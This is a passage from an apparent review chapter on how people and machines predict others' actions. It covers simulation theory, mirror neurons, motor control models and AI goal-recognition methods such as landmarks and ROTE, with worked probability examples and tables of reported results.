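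*How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* (Samuel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bias depends on which perspective people respond from first. Participants looked down at a grid containing two digits, such as a 6 and a 9, and had to find the 6 as it appeared to a figure sitting at one edge. They pressed a button for its position, from their own side of the grid in one block of trials and from the figure's side in another. Those who began with their own side were 206 milliseconds faster from that side than from the figure's. Those who began with the figure's side were not reliably faster from their own. Because one block of practice removed the advantage, the egocentric starting point is probably a habit of attention rather than a fixed feature of how people represent others, at least for judgments about space.

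Infants may begin with the altercentric error. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, a 2025 study that measured infants' pupil size, reports that another person's mistaken view affected nine-month-olds' memory of where an object was, and that this effect seemed to be gone by 18 months. One theory holds that such errors help infants predict the actions of people with false beliefs, because an infant who misremembers the object as being where the other person thinks it is would look in the right place for that person's next action. The study found no relation between infants' memory errors and their predictions, but it was a weak test because the infants did not predict actions from false beliefs. The 18-month-olds expected the agent to reach for the object's true location whatever she believed.

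### The argument from error

Stich and Nichols instead used errors to argue against simulation. Observers who predict others with their own planner should reproduce even the quirks they have never noticed in themselves, while observers who rely on a theory will fail to predict any quirk the theory omits.

People fail to predict many quirks of human behavior. In a study by psychologist Ellen Langer, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When the seller later tried to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96. Stich described the situation to large classes of students, and almost none predicted the difference. In another experiment, shoppers who compared a row of identical garments strongly preferred those on the right, and nearly all denied that position had affected their choice.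 People who imagine the scene do not expect this preference either.

Kühberger and colleagues tried to reproduce Langer's result and could not. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, reply that their argument does not depend on how common the effect is. In their own version, people who chose their tickets asked for more than people who did not. Observers watched a videotape of the ticket being handed over and of the request for a selling price, and failed to predict this difference. Kühberger and colleagues suggested that seeing the person on tape might have discouraged observers from simulating. Nichols and colleagues answer that people can usually see those whose behaviour they predict, so simulation would explain little of everyday prediction if it stopped working in that situation.

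They also describe an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler on the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. Students examined a mug, imagined owning it, and predicted the price at which they would give it up. The experimenters then gave them the mug and made real offers. In one group, the average predicted price was $3.73 and the average actual price was $5.40. Students who had not made a prediction wanted $6.46.

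Both sides can cite this result in their arguments from error. A simulation theorist would say that the students are projecting the indifference of someone without a mug onto a future self who has one. Loewenstein later found with Van Boven and Dunning that people make the same kind of error about each other. Owners overestimated what buyers would pay, and buyers underestimated what owners would ask. Nichols and colleagues object that hardly anything is easier to imagine than owning a mug one has just examined, so a working simulation should have predicted the price correctly. They and the simulation theorists disagree about whether pretending to own something produces the attachment that comes with owning it. If it does not, a shared planner would receive the right belief as input, but not the feeling that raises the price.

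Short and Riggs extend this reply to a well-known failure of prediction. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 participants obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks, up to the strongest available. Fourteen psychology students who had read a detailed description predicted that between 0% and 3% of participants would go that far. Short and Riggs argue that the students' simulations left out the tendency to conform because the students were calm, while the participants were under pressure from an authority in the room. They suggest that errors in less emotional situations occur because the observer reasons slowly and carefully about a choice that the actor makes quickly.

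Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. If a simulation can omit whatever the observer does not currently feel, then almost any wrong prediction is compatible with a shared planner. The explanations would be more convincing if researchers showed that predictions improve when observers are under the same pressure as the actor. Short and Riggs cite an experiment in which observers watched through a one-way mirror as someone received false feedback about their skill. The observers continued to believe the feedback after learning it was false. But they were forming their own opinion of the person's skill, not predicting what the person would go on believing.

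### Errors that lean the wrong way

In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) accepts that wrong inputs to a simulation can explain the curse of knowledge. Her objection concerns systematic errors that are not biased towards the observer's own perspective. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult saw someone take a bead from a dish of red and green beads and hide it in a bag. Only the child knew that the bead was green. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, most four-year-olds said red. A child who projected their own knowledge would say green, and one who simulated the adult's ignorance would say that the adult did not know. Saxe concludes that the children were applying the false rule that people who do not know something get it wrong.

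Short and Riggs offer an explanation that doesn't need the rule. To simulate the adult, the child suppresses the fact that the bead is green. This also blocks "green" as an answer, which leaves red. Their account explains the child's answer, but both accounts imply that children will name a colour in the dish other than the bead's true colour, so the bead task can't be used to choose between them.

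A study of married couples is harder for simulation theory to explain. Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives how much responsibility they bore for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. They claimed too much responsibility for both kinds of event, probably because people remember their own actions best. Yet they expected their spouses to take credit for the good events and avoid blame for the bad ones. Short and Riggs say that the spouses failed to simulate the effect of memory. That would explain why they did not expect each other to claim too much blame, but if they had only left out a bias, they should have predicted unbiased answers. Instead they predicted a bias that was not there. When undergraduates made similar predictions, 83% explained at least one by saying that people want to look good, which is a theory about people and was wrong in this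 case.

Nichols and Stich later softened their position and proposed that people probably simulate where their predictions are accurate and use something else where they are not. Saxe disagrees because a rough theory can also be right most of the time. She allows for a hybrid in which knowledge about minds sets up the inputs of a simulation and corrects its results. A hybrid can accommodate all these errors, including those of the spouses, and is compatible with a shared planner, but accepting it means giving up the claim that observers need no theory.

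### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers have usually measured egocentric bias by comparing people's own choices with their predictions for others. Bazinger and Kühberger (2012), in *Is social projection based on simulation or theory?*, argue that telling simulation from theory requires new methods. A match between choices and predictions could come from a shared planner, from Dawes's statistical reasoning or from a rule of thumb. Some other results would be more informative:

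| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| People who have a quirk predict it in others, although they do not know they have it | A shared planner |
| Learning about a quirk changes people's predictions but not their own choices | Stored knowledge about minds |
| People predict a bias that neither they nor the actor has | A false theory |
| A person's own choice affects their predictions no more than a stranger's choice does | Statistical reasoning from a sample |

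An experimenter could test whether people use the same planner to make choices and to predict them by biasing their choices without their noticing. Suppose the experimenter rewards people slightly more often for choosing the item on the right, until they favour it. They then predict what a stranger without this training will choose from a similar row. If they use the same planner for both tasks, their predictions should shift to the right along with their choices. If they predict with a separate planner, only their choices should shift. The experimenter would have to exclude anyone who noticed their own preference, because they could reasonably treat it as evidence about other people.

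## Mirror neurons and motor simulation

If people predict others with the same machinery they use to act, some brain cells should be active in both tasks. In the early 1990s, researchers in Parma found such cells in macaque monkeys, and simulation theorists soon took an interest. But the cells respond to actions as simple as grasping a raisin, so it is unclear how much they have to do with planning.

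### What the researchers recorded

Mirror neurons are in area F5 of the premotor cortex, which helps control hand and mouth movements. In *Understanding motor events* (1992), di Pellegrino and colleagues reported that many F5 neurons fire both when a monkey grasps, holds or tears something and when it sees an experimenter make a related movement. Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues named these cells mirror neurons in *Action recognition in the premotor cortex* (1996). They recorded 532 F5 neurons in two monkeys and identified 92 as mirror neurons.

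In a typical trial, an experimenter grasped a raisin on a tray, then moved the tray towards the monkey, which took the raisin. The neuron fired during the experimenter's grasp, stopped while the tray moved, and fired again during the monkey's own grasp. It fired only weakly if the experimenter grasped the raisin with pliers. Mirror neurons did not respond to food alone or to a hand that mimed grasping without an object. In about 30% of them, the action the monkey saw and the action it made had to match closely, down to the type of grip. Most of the others required only a looser match.

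Two later experiments suggested that mirror neurons respond to more than visible movement. In 2001, Umiltà and colleagues had monkeys watch a hand reach behind a screen. More than half of the mirror neurons they tested still fired when the monkey knew there was an object there, but did not fire for the same visible movement when the monkey knew there was nothing there.

In 2005, Fogassi and colleagues recorded mirror neurons in the inferior parietal lobule, a region connected to F5. They trained monkeys to grasp food and eat it, or to grasp an item and put it in a container, which was sometimes next to the monkey's mouth so that the two movements were similar. Some neurons fired more when the grasp led to eating, and others when it led to placing. Some of these neurons showed the same preference when the monkey watched an experimenter do the same tasks. Fogassi and colleagues concluded that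 these neurons let the monkey "read" the actor's intention.

### The simulationist reading

Gallese and Goldman argued in 1998 that mirror neurons support simulation theory. According to Csibra's *Action mirroring and action understanding* (2007), they proposed that the observer guesses the actor's goal, feeds it into their own motor system in a "pretend" mode, and checks whether the resulting action matches what the actor does. This applies simulation theory's off-line procedure to movement.

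The procedure needs something to stop the observer from carrying out the simulated action, and some F5 neurons may help. In *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009) recorded 64 neurons that send signals directly to the spinal cord. About half changed their activity when the monkey watched an experimenter pick up an object. Seventeen stopped firing completely while the monkey watched, but fired when the monkey itself grasped food. Kraskov and colleagues speculate that this suppression helps keep the monkey still.

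Gallese and other researchers later moved to a different account, direct matching. It holds that seeing an action makes the observer's motor system "resonate", and that the observer then recognises the goal because they know what the same movement achieves when they make it. The observer therefore starts with the movement, rather than with a guess about the goal as in Gallese and Goldman's account.

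Both accounts assume that a mirror neuron represents the same thing during watching and acting, but a neuron can fire in both cases without doing so. Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov (2020), in *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex*, found that F5 as a whole represented grasping similarly in the two cases. In the primary motor cortex, which is closer to the muscles, many cells were active during watching, but the overall pattern differed from that during acting. *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions* found less support for the assumption in F5. Monkeys handled identical objects in three ways, and most of the time the neurons did not use the same code to distinguish observed actions as they used for the monkey's own. About a fifth of the neurons had periods in which the codes matched. Some F5 cells may therefore represent the same thing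 during watching and acting, but most of them probably do not.

### Motor models and predictive coding

*A unifying computational framework for motor control and social interaction* (Wolpert, Doya and Kawato, 2003) describes how a motor system could interpret someone else's movements. Its model, MOSAIC, contains many pairs of internal models, each pair suited to a different situation. In each pair, an inverse model, or controller, produces the motor command needed to achieve a desired result, and a forward model, or predictor, predicts the command's effect.

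Suppose someone lifts a teapot without knowing whether it is full. One predictor expects an empty pot to be 10 centimetres off the table after a moment, and another expects a full pot to have risen 4 centimetres. The pot is actually at 9 centimetres, so the predictors' errors are 1 and 5. MOSAIC turns each error e into a probability, called a responsibility. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the calculation is:

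responsibility = exp(−e² / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−e² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over all the predictors. If σ is 2 centimetres, the empty-pot predictor gets a responsibility of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.04), or about 0.95, and its controller takes over most of the lifting.

To interpret another person's movements, each of the observer's controllers produces the command it would give in the actor's position. These commands go to the predictors instead of the muscles, and the system compares the predictions with the actor's next movement. The controllers whose predictors are most accurate form a sequence, such as 2, 4, 3, 1, that would reproduce what the actor did. In preliminary simulations, a system of this kind learned by imitation to swing a jointed stick upright.

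Wolpert and colleagues argue that observers need their own motor system to predict other people, because other people are very hard to model from scratch. People can try any command on their own arm and see what happens, but they can't do the same with a stranger, who may leave. Wolpert and colleagues also suggest that observers could add separate structures to represent how others differ from them. The predictor would then be partly shared with the observer's own motor control and partly dedicated to predicting others.

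Selecting a motor command is still a long way from planning a route:

| | What it takes in | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | The current state and a desired result | A motor command |
| Forward model | The current state and a motor command | The predicted next state |
| Planner | A goal, a situation and a model of what actions do | The actions that serve the goal, found by comparing their consequences |

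At the junction in the maze, an observer's motor system can produce a step towards the gap as easily as a step around the wall. Recognising the actor's step does not reveal the length of either route, so it does not show which goal the step serves. If someone opens the wall beyond the gap, the commands for each step stay the same and provide no basis for MOSAIC to change its prediction.

Planning requires a model of what actions do, and a forward model provides one. An observer could plan by feeding each predicted state back into the model, following several sequences of actions, and comparing where they lead. Wolpert and colleagues also propose a version of MOSAIC with higher layers for sequences and goals, but in 2003 they had not yet simulated its use for understanding actions.

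The other main account is predictive coding. *Learning to understand others' actions* introduces it with the example of a person in the street who raises a hand, either to hail a taxi or to swat a wasp. The movement may be identical in both cases, so matching alone cannot reveal the intention. In predictive coding, the observer guesses the intention from the context, uses that guess to predict a movement, and uses the predicted movement to predict what they should see. Each level passes its prediction errors to the level above, and the observer revises the guess until the errors are as small as possible.

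Suppose people raise a hand in this way with probability 0.8 if they want a taxi and 0.6 if a wasp is bothering them. On a busy road, where the observer starts with a probability of 0.9 that the person wants a taxi, seeing the hand go up raises it to 0.92. In a garden, where the observer starts at 0.05, the same movement raises it only to 0.07, so nearly all the information about the intention comes from the context.

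This is Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning. Predictive coding specifies how the levels of the system exchange predictions and errors, but not how the observer knows what someone with a given intention will do. The observer could get the 0.8 from a planner or from having seen many people hail taxis.

### Whether observers need their motor system

The motor activity that occurs when people watch an action could help them understand it or could be only a by-product. To assess this, Avenanti, Candidi and Urgesi (2013), in *Vicarious motor activation during action perception*, reviewed studies of people with motor system damage and studies that disrupted the motor system with brain stimulation. They found compelling evidence that motor activity is critical for perceiving and understanding actions, but called for more research on when observers need it. Patri and colleagues (2020) later found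 that briefly disrupting the inferior parietal lobule made people worse at attributing intentions to actions.

Aglioti and colleagues (2008) found similar evidence in basketball. Professional players, coaches and sports journalists, and people with no experience of the game watched films of free throws that stopped partway, and predicted whether the ball would go in. The players made accurate predictions earlier than the others, apparently by reading the thrower's body before the ball left the hand. Coaches and journalists had also watched a great many throws, so the players' advantage probably came from making throws themselves. But everyone knew what the thrower was trying to do, so they could predict the outcome of the movement without working out what the thrower would choose.

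In *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding*, Hickok (2009) argues that the theory had never been tested in monkeys. Disrupting area F5 impairs a monkey's grasping, but nobody had reported that it also impairs its understanding of grasping. Supporters answered that such a test is not feasible because the mirror system covers several regions on both sides of the brain and other systems can also recognise actions. Hickok replies that if understanding depends on the motor system, damage that impairs movement should still impair understanding to some degree.

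He also offers simpler explanations of the two later experiments. A monkey that sees a hand disappear behind a screen may just remember the food. In the eating and placing experiment, the monkey's brain may recognise the goal without the parietal neurons and then prepare for what usually follows, such as opening the mouth. Those neurons would fire differently in the two cases because they receive different signals from this preparation.

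Some of Hickok's best evidence comes from people with brain damage. In one study of 21 patients with limb apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, seven had no difficulty recognising gestures. In another, a patient used objects perfectly but recognised only 20% of actions. Damage can therefore impair either the performance or the recognition of actions alone, although the two often decline together. In a study of 37 patients, the correlation between using objects and recognising pantomimes was 0.58.

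Training can also separate motor responses from understanding. Normally, watching someone move their index finger makes the observer's index finger muscles easier to activate. Catmur and colleagues trained people to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and their index finger when they saw a little finger move. Afterwards, seeing an index finger move had more effect on the little finger muscles. Participants could presumably still tell the two fingers apart, so the motor response probably reflects learned associations and is not what lets people recognise the movement.

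People born without arms provide a more direct test, because they have never had the motor commands that a simulation of hand movements would use. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that if they do as well as other people on a task, the task does not require this kind of simulation. Vannuscorps and Caramazza reported in 2016 that people born without upper limbs perceive and interpret hand actions normally. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* summarizes the studies of limb absence, in which participants were as accurate and as fast as other people, made the same kinds of biased judgment, and used very similar brain networks. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about some people born with facial paralysis.

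These studies show that people can recognise actions without motor simulation, but people with arms may still use it. Someone born without arms may also have developed an unusually good visual system to compensate. A follow-up, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, revises the earlier conclusion. Participants born without upper limbs again recognised clear pantomimes normally, but they were less accurate with arm actions than leg actions when the display was reduced to a few moving points of light. Motor simulation therefore seems to help when an action is hard to see.

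Infants also form expectations about actions they cannot perform. Liu, Brooks and Spelke found in 2019 that some three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for objects themselves, expect reaching to be efficient. Csibra describes an experiment with six- to eight-month-olds in which two obstacles blocked a hand's way to a ball. The infants were less surprised when the arm bent around both obstacles in an S shape, which no human arm can do, than when the hand pushed one obstacle aside. They seemed to judge the reach by its efficiency without considering what an arm can do. Neither result suggests that the infants were running their own motor commands, although the evidence at three months is weak.

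### Goals first, movements second

Csibra accepts that motor simulation happens but argues that it results from understanding an action rather than producing that understanding. In his account, the observer first works out the actor's goal outside the motor system, using what they see and know about the situation. Their motor system then uses this goal to predict the movements that will achieve it. This mirroring helps the observer follow the action as it happens.

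This explains several findings that direct matching has trouble explaining. Mirror neurons do not respond to mimed grasps, although the movement is much like a real grasp. Monkeys that spent two months watching experimenters pick up food with sticks developed mirror neurons that responded to the sight, although the monkeys never learned to use the sticks. These neurons also fired when the monkeys grasped food by hand, which achieves the same goal with a different movement.

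Mirroring also tends to be ahead of the observed action. Grasping neurons begin to fire hundreds of milliseconds before the hand reaches the object. In another experiment, people watched someone bend and straighten a wrist in a steady rhythm, and the excitability of their own muscles followed that rhythm about 160 milliseconds early. They could predict the movement from its rhythm alone, so mirroring does not always need a goal.

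Csibra thinks the eating and placing experiment poses a dilemma for supporters of direct matching. If the experimenter grasped the food slightly differently in the two cases, the neurons could be responding to details of the movement, and the experiment doesn't show that the monkey understood the intention. If the grasps were identical, the monkey's motor system could not have worked out the intention by copying them, so the monkey must have inferred it from the food and the container. This is a strong argument about that experiment, but small differences in movement can sometimes be evidence of intention, and an observer could use them together with the context.

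Csibra also relates mirroring to the equation behind inverse planning. To infer a goal, an observer needs the probability of the action given each goal. He says the observer can estimate this by remembering how often the action and the outcome have occurred together, by feeding the goal into their own motor system to see what action it produces, or by judging how efficiently the action leads to the goal. Motor simulation works only for familiar goals and actors with bodies like the observer's. Judging efficiency is the teleological stance, and it also works for balls on a screen. If observers plan at all when they infer goals, on Csibra's account they do so mainly outside the motor system.

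Heyes and Catmur (2022) reach a compatible conclusion in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, their reassessment of the field. They think brain areas with mirror neurons contribute to low-level processing of observed actions, such as telling one grip from another, but not to high-level interpretation, such as inferring intentions. Such a motor system could help an observer predict how a hand will close around a cup, but another process would have to predict which cup the person will choose.

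### Cells that track a partner's choices

Other experiments have looked for the neural mechanisms of choice itself. In *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* (2019), Grabenhorst, Báez-Mendoza and colleagues recorded neurons in the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in reward and emotion, while two monkeys took turns choosing between objects. The monkeys learned the objects' values partly by watching each other. Before the recorded monkey chose, activity in some neurons changed from representing the objects' values to representing the choice. Other neurons showed the same pattern before the partner chose, and Grabenhorst and colleagues call these simulation neurons.

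This activity is closer to planning than anything in the mirror-neuron studies, because it shows signs of comparing the values of the partner's options. Separate neurons carried out a process for the partner similar to the monkey's own decision-making. That looks more like a dedicated mechanism built on the same principles than the reuse of the observer's own decision-making system that simulation theory usually proposes. The two sets of neurons may still share inputs, and nobody has shown that the monkeys needed the simulation neurons to predict their partners.

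Brain imaging in humans gives more support to shared machinery. In 2012, Suzuki and colleagues scanned people while they learned to predict another person's choices. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options, followed the same kind of learning signal whether people were learning for themselves or simulating the other person. Other prefrontal areas responded when the other person's choice was unexpected, which helped to correct the simulation. In the same year, Nicolle and colleagues asked people to choose between smaller immediate rewards and larger delayed ones, sometimes according to a partner's preferences. When people chose for themselves, activity in the ventromedial region followed their own preferences, and activity in a region above it followed the partner's. The pattern reversed when they chose for the partner.

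These results are compatible with the recordings from monkeys. A scanner measures the combined activity of many neurons, so separate cells for oneself and for others could look like one shared region if they lie side by side. Only single-cell recordings could show whether the cells are separate or shared.

The choices in these experiments were also simple and did not involve finding a route. *Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation* (Grabenhorst and Schultz, 2021) reports that the activity of some amygdala neurons predicts the length of the action sequence a monkey is planning to obtain its own reward. Recording these neurons while the monkey watches a partner begin a sequence would test whether the monkey also plans several steps ahead as if it were the partner.

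## Predicting agents from scripts, landmarks and past regularities

A monkey that has often watched its partner perform the same sequence of actions could also predict the rest from memory, without planning. AI researchers have tested several ways to leave out some or all of the planning. Many of these researchers work on goal recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal from some of its actions.

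### A planner call for every goal

Early goal-recognition systems compared an agent's actions with a library of stored plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner. Its method keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for that goal includes the observed actions. If the agent wastes even one step, the method may rule out every goal.

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, relaxed this test. For each goal G, a planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then:

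P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, as in the maze models. Unlike those models, this method does not need the cost of every action in every square, and it still works if the observer misses some of the actor's moves.

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) gives an example that can be solved with or without a planner. An actor is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. At the start, E sits on A, D sits on B, and R and S lie on the table. The observer sees only two moves, the actor lifting E off A and later putting it on D. Picking up or putting down a block counts as one step.

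Spelling RED takes 6 actions, two each to put D on the table, E on D and R on E. BED also takes 6. SAD takes 8, because the actor has to move E out of the way before it can pick up A. If an actor spelling SAD put E on D, it would have to take E off again, which would raise the total to 10.

Every plan for RED or BED includes the two observed moves, so the moves have probability 1 under either goal. For SAD, Δ is 10 − 8 = 2, and with β = 1 the moves have probability 0.12. If the three words were equally likely at first, RED and BED now have a probability of 0.47 each, and SAD has 0.06.

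The planner has to solve two problems per goal, so if each possible word is a goal, 3 words require solving 6 problems and 20 words require 40. Ramírez and Geffner ran tests with 20 words in which the observer saw half of the actor's actions. An optimal planner took about 24 minutes and always ranked the true word among the most likely. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but ranked the true word among the most likely 54% of the time.

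### Counting unavoidable steps

Pereira and colleagues avoid these planner calls by using landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. For RED, one landmark is that E is on D. The observer lists the landmarks of each goal once, then counts how many the actor has achieved.

A second version of the method scores each part of the goal separately and averages the scores. For RED, the actor has achieved the only landmark for having nothing on top of R, all three for putting E on D, one of the three for putting R on E, and one of the three for putting D on the table. The average is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 4, or about 0.67.

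| After the two observed moves | RED | BED | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from the planner's costs (β = 1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Landmarks achieved | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Average score over the parts of the goal | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The actor was spelling RED, and both landmark methods rank it first. The actor's two moves fit RED and BED equally well, but RED is ahead because R was already on the table with nothing on top of it. The average score even ranks SAD above BED, although the actor has just put E where SAD needs A. A goal's average score can never fall as the actor moves, so steps away from the goal do not count against it.

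Landmarks would also help little at the junction in the earlier maze example. The actor could reach either goal through the gap or around the wall, so neither route is a landmark of either goal. Counting landmarks therefore leaves out the evidence from the route the actor did not take.

Pereira and colleagues tested their methods on thousands of problems from 15 domains. They counted an answer as accurate if the goals a method returned included the true one, so a method could improve its accuracy by returning more goals. The table shows results when the observer saw half of the actor's actions. The block problems had 20 possible goals, and the dock problems, in which robots and cranes move containers, had about seven.

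| | Blocks: accuracy, goals returned, seconds | Dock: accuracy, goals returned, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, best score only | 65%, 1.1, 0.18 | 67%, 1.0, 0.56 |
| Landmarks, scores within 0.1 of the best | 86%, 3.1, 0.19 | 98%, 3.2, 0.57 |
| Relaxed plans (2009 method) | 98%, 2.6, 2.5 | 73%, 2.3, 4.5 |
| Full planner (2010 method) | 84%, 7.2, 1,284 | 33%, 2.0, 1,502 |

The relaxed plans come from a fast approximation in Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 work. It ignores that actions can undo earlier progress, so it can easily find a rough plan without search. In their tests on word problems, it took 0.35 seconds, compared with 1,288 seconds for the exact method, and the two methods agreed about 84% of the time.

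Landmarks were by far the fastest method in both domains. They were less accurate than relaxed plans on the block problems but more accurate on the dock problems when allowed to return about three goals. The full planner's low accuracy is not good evidence against planning, because its average times exceeded the 20-minute limit and many runs probably never finished. When the observer saw 30% of the actions or fewer, landmarks tended to do no better than the other methods, and sometimes did worse, because few of those actions achieved a landmark.

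### What usually comes next

An observer who has seen many people cook and then eat can expect someone who is cooking to eat soon, without thinking about the person's goal. In *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, Thornton and Tamir (2021) tested how well people know such regularities. They used film scripts, a survey of how Americans spend their days, online instructions and annotated videos to estimate how often one action follows another. In five studies, 627 participants rated how likely someone doing one action was to do another next.

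In the four studies where the researchers could average the ratings for each pair of actions, the averages correlated with the real frequencies at 0.34 to 0.38, which was 40% to 55% of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the data. Individuals were less accurate, with average correlations between 0.13 and 0.20. Thornton and Tamir also cite an earlier finding that people know very accurately how likely one emotion is to follow another.

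People knew which actions tend to occur close together better than they knew their order. For order alone, the correlations were only 0.09 to 0.20. This suggests that people rely partly on association, because someone who worked out why people cook should know that cooking comes before eating. But the order of many actions may vary in real life, which would also lower these correlations.

Participants rated pairs of actions without any context, so the studies do not show how much people use this knowledge when they can see the actor's situation. The studies also do not show how participants arrived at their ratings. A participant who was asked whether running follows stretching might have remembered seeing runners stretch or might have thought about why people stretch.

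### Programs as explanations of behaviour

Frequencies like these do not specify what a particular person will do in a particular place. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) represent scripts as computer programs, which can respond to the actor's surroundings. They argue that an observer can predict what a pedestrian stepping into a crosswalk will do without knowing the pedestrian's destination.

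Their method, ROTE, works as follows:

1. A language model receives a record of what the actor saw and did, and writes up to 30 short Python programs that might produce this behaviour.
2. Each program predicts an action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others.
3. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with a prior, which is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text. ROTE replaces programs that predict almost nothing correctly.
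4. The remaining programs predict the next action, with the more probable ones counting for more.

Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1, so the action a program predicts has a probability of 0.9 and each of the other five has a probability of 0.02. One program predicts all four observed moves, and another predicts only the first three. The four moves are then 0.9 / 0.02 = 45 times as probable under the first program. If the two programs had equal priors, the first now has a probability of about 0.98.

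Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent could move in four directions, stay put, or pick up and put down blocks. They wrote code for ten routines, such as patrolling the edge or carrying a green block to a corner. Ten people also acted out the routines from descriptions, without seeing the code. In a third test, set in a household simulator, a language model controlled the agent, and ROTE predicted which of 19 tools the agent would use next.

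The researchers compared ROTE with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions, and with a language model that predicted actions directly. They also compared it with AutoToM, which applies Bayesian inverse planning to goals and beliefs suggested by a language model. The table shows the proportion of actions each method predicted correctly with whichever of three language models worked best for it.

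| | Scripted agents, next ten moves | People, next ten moves | Household agents, next tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Direct prediction by a language model | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| AutoToM | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

ROTE also did significantly better than behaviour cloning in all three settings. In the grid, the researchers then moved scripted agents to a new layout and used the old programs to predict them without updating the programs. ROTE's accuracy fell but remained higher than the other methods' accuracy. A rule such as "go right until you reach a wall" still works when the walls move, unlike a record of the agent's past positions.

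ROTE predicted people's next moves about as accurately as 25 human observers did, even though the observers had seen three earlier runs by the same actor and ROTE saw only the current one. ROTE was better at predicting some repetitive routines, such as moving up where possible and otherwise down, while people were better at predicting goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. People were also better at predicting a clockwise patrol, so goals do not fully explain the difference.

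The comparison with AutoToM is weak evidence against inverse planning. With two of the three language models, AutoToM scored zero in all three settings. Guessing among six actions would be right about 17% of the time, so in the grid AutoToM was probably failing to give usable answers. Even its best score for predicting people was no better than chance. The language models had only 8 or 16 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025, and a stronger model might help AutoToM more than ROTE. A fairer comparison would have included an inverse-planning model that used an ordinary search algorithm and the rules of the grid.

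The choice of tasks also favoured ROTE. In the grid, the scripted agents followed programs the researchers had written, and the people acted out the same routines. Someone looking for food or avoiding an acquaintance might be harder to describe in a short program. For the household agents, forcing ROTE to write strict lists of states and rules made its predictions worse, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such cases better.

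### How much planning remains

These methods differ in how far they avoid planning for each goal at the moment of prediction. A landmark method never compares the actor's options, but it needs the same model of actions as a planner. To find landmarks, the algorithm works backwards from the goal and looks for facts that the actor may be unable to avoid. It tests each fact by removing the actions that would make it true and checking whether the goal is still achievable in a simplified version of the problem. Finding every landmark is as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, so the algorithm finds only some of them. If someone rearranges the blocks, it has to repeat the search.

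*Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) shows how to convert a library of stored plans into a planning problem, so that a planner can recognize the plans in it. A library is less flexible than a planner when an actor pursues two goals at once. Someone who is cooking dinner and packing for a trip may switch back and forth between the tasks, and a library with a separate plan for each does not specify which combinations are possible.

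Whether ROTE plans when it predicts depends on the program it is running, because it can write any Python program, including a planner. Three of the ten routines in the grid use A* search to find paths. A program that reproduces one of them exactly would also have to search for a path, or use a shortcut that gives the same answer. But one ROTE program that Jha and colleagues print picks a free direction at random unless the agent is standing on a block. It checks where each move would lead, to avoid walls, but does not compare how well the moves serve a goal.

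A script, like a stored table of routes, can contain the results of earlier planning. For example, a commuter may have compared several trains before choosing the 8.15.

### When a script is enough

A script works well when a convention, a habit or the layout of a place leads people to act the same way each time. It can even predict better than inverse planning if the actor is following a rule. For example, an agent that walks left until it reaches a wall, then right until it reaches another, may not want to be at either wall. M2, the maze model in which goals can change, would have to represent each turn as a change of goal and could not reliably predict the next turn.

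Scripts become unreliable when the usual steps no longer serve the actor's goal. Suppose an actor at the junction has always gone around the wall, and the observer can explain this with either a script, "go around the wall", or a program that finds the shortest route to A. Both have predicted every move so far, so their relative probabilities still depend only on the prior. Suppose the script has a probability of 0.8 because it is simpler.

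Someone then opens the wall beyond the gap, making the gap the shortest way to A. With ε = 0.1 and only two options, the observer should expect the actor to go around with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the actor goes through the gap instead, the probability of the script falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. The observer then relies mainly on the program that searches for a route.

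## Replacing the planner with a trained network

Planning from scratch for every goal in every new maze takes a lot of computation. Amortised inference moves this work into training. A network learns from many examples, then handles each new case in a single pass from input to output.

### Learning the answer at the junction

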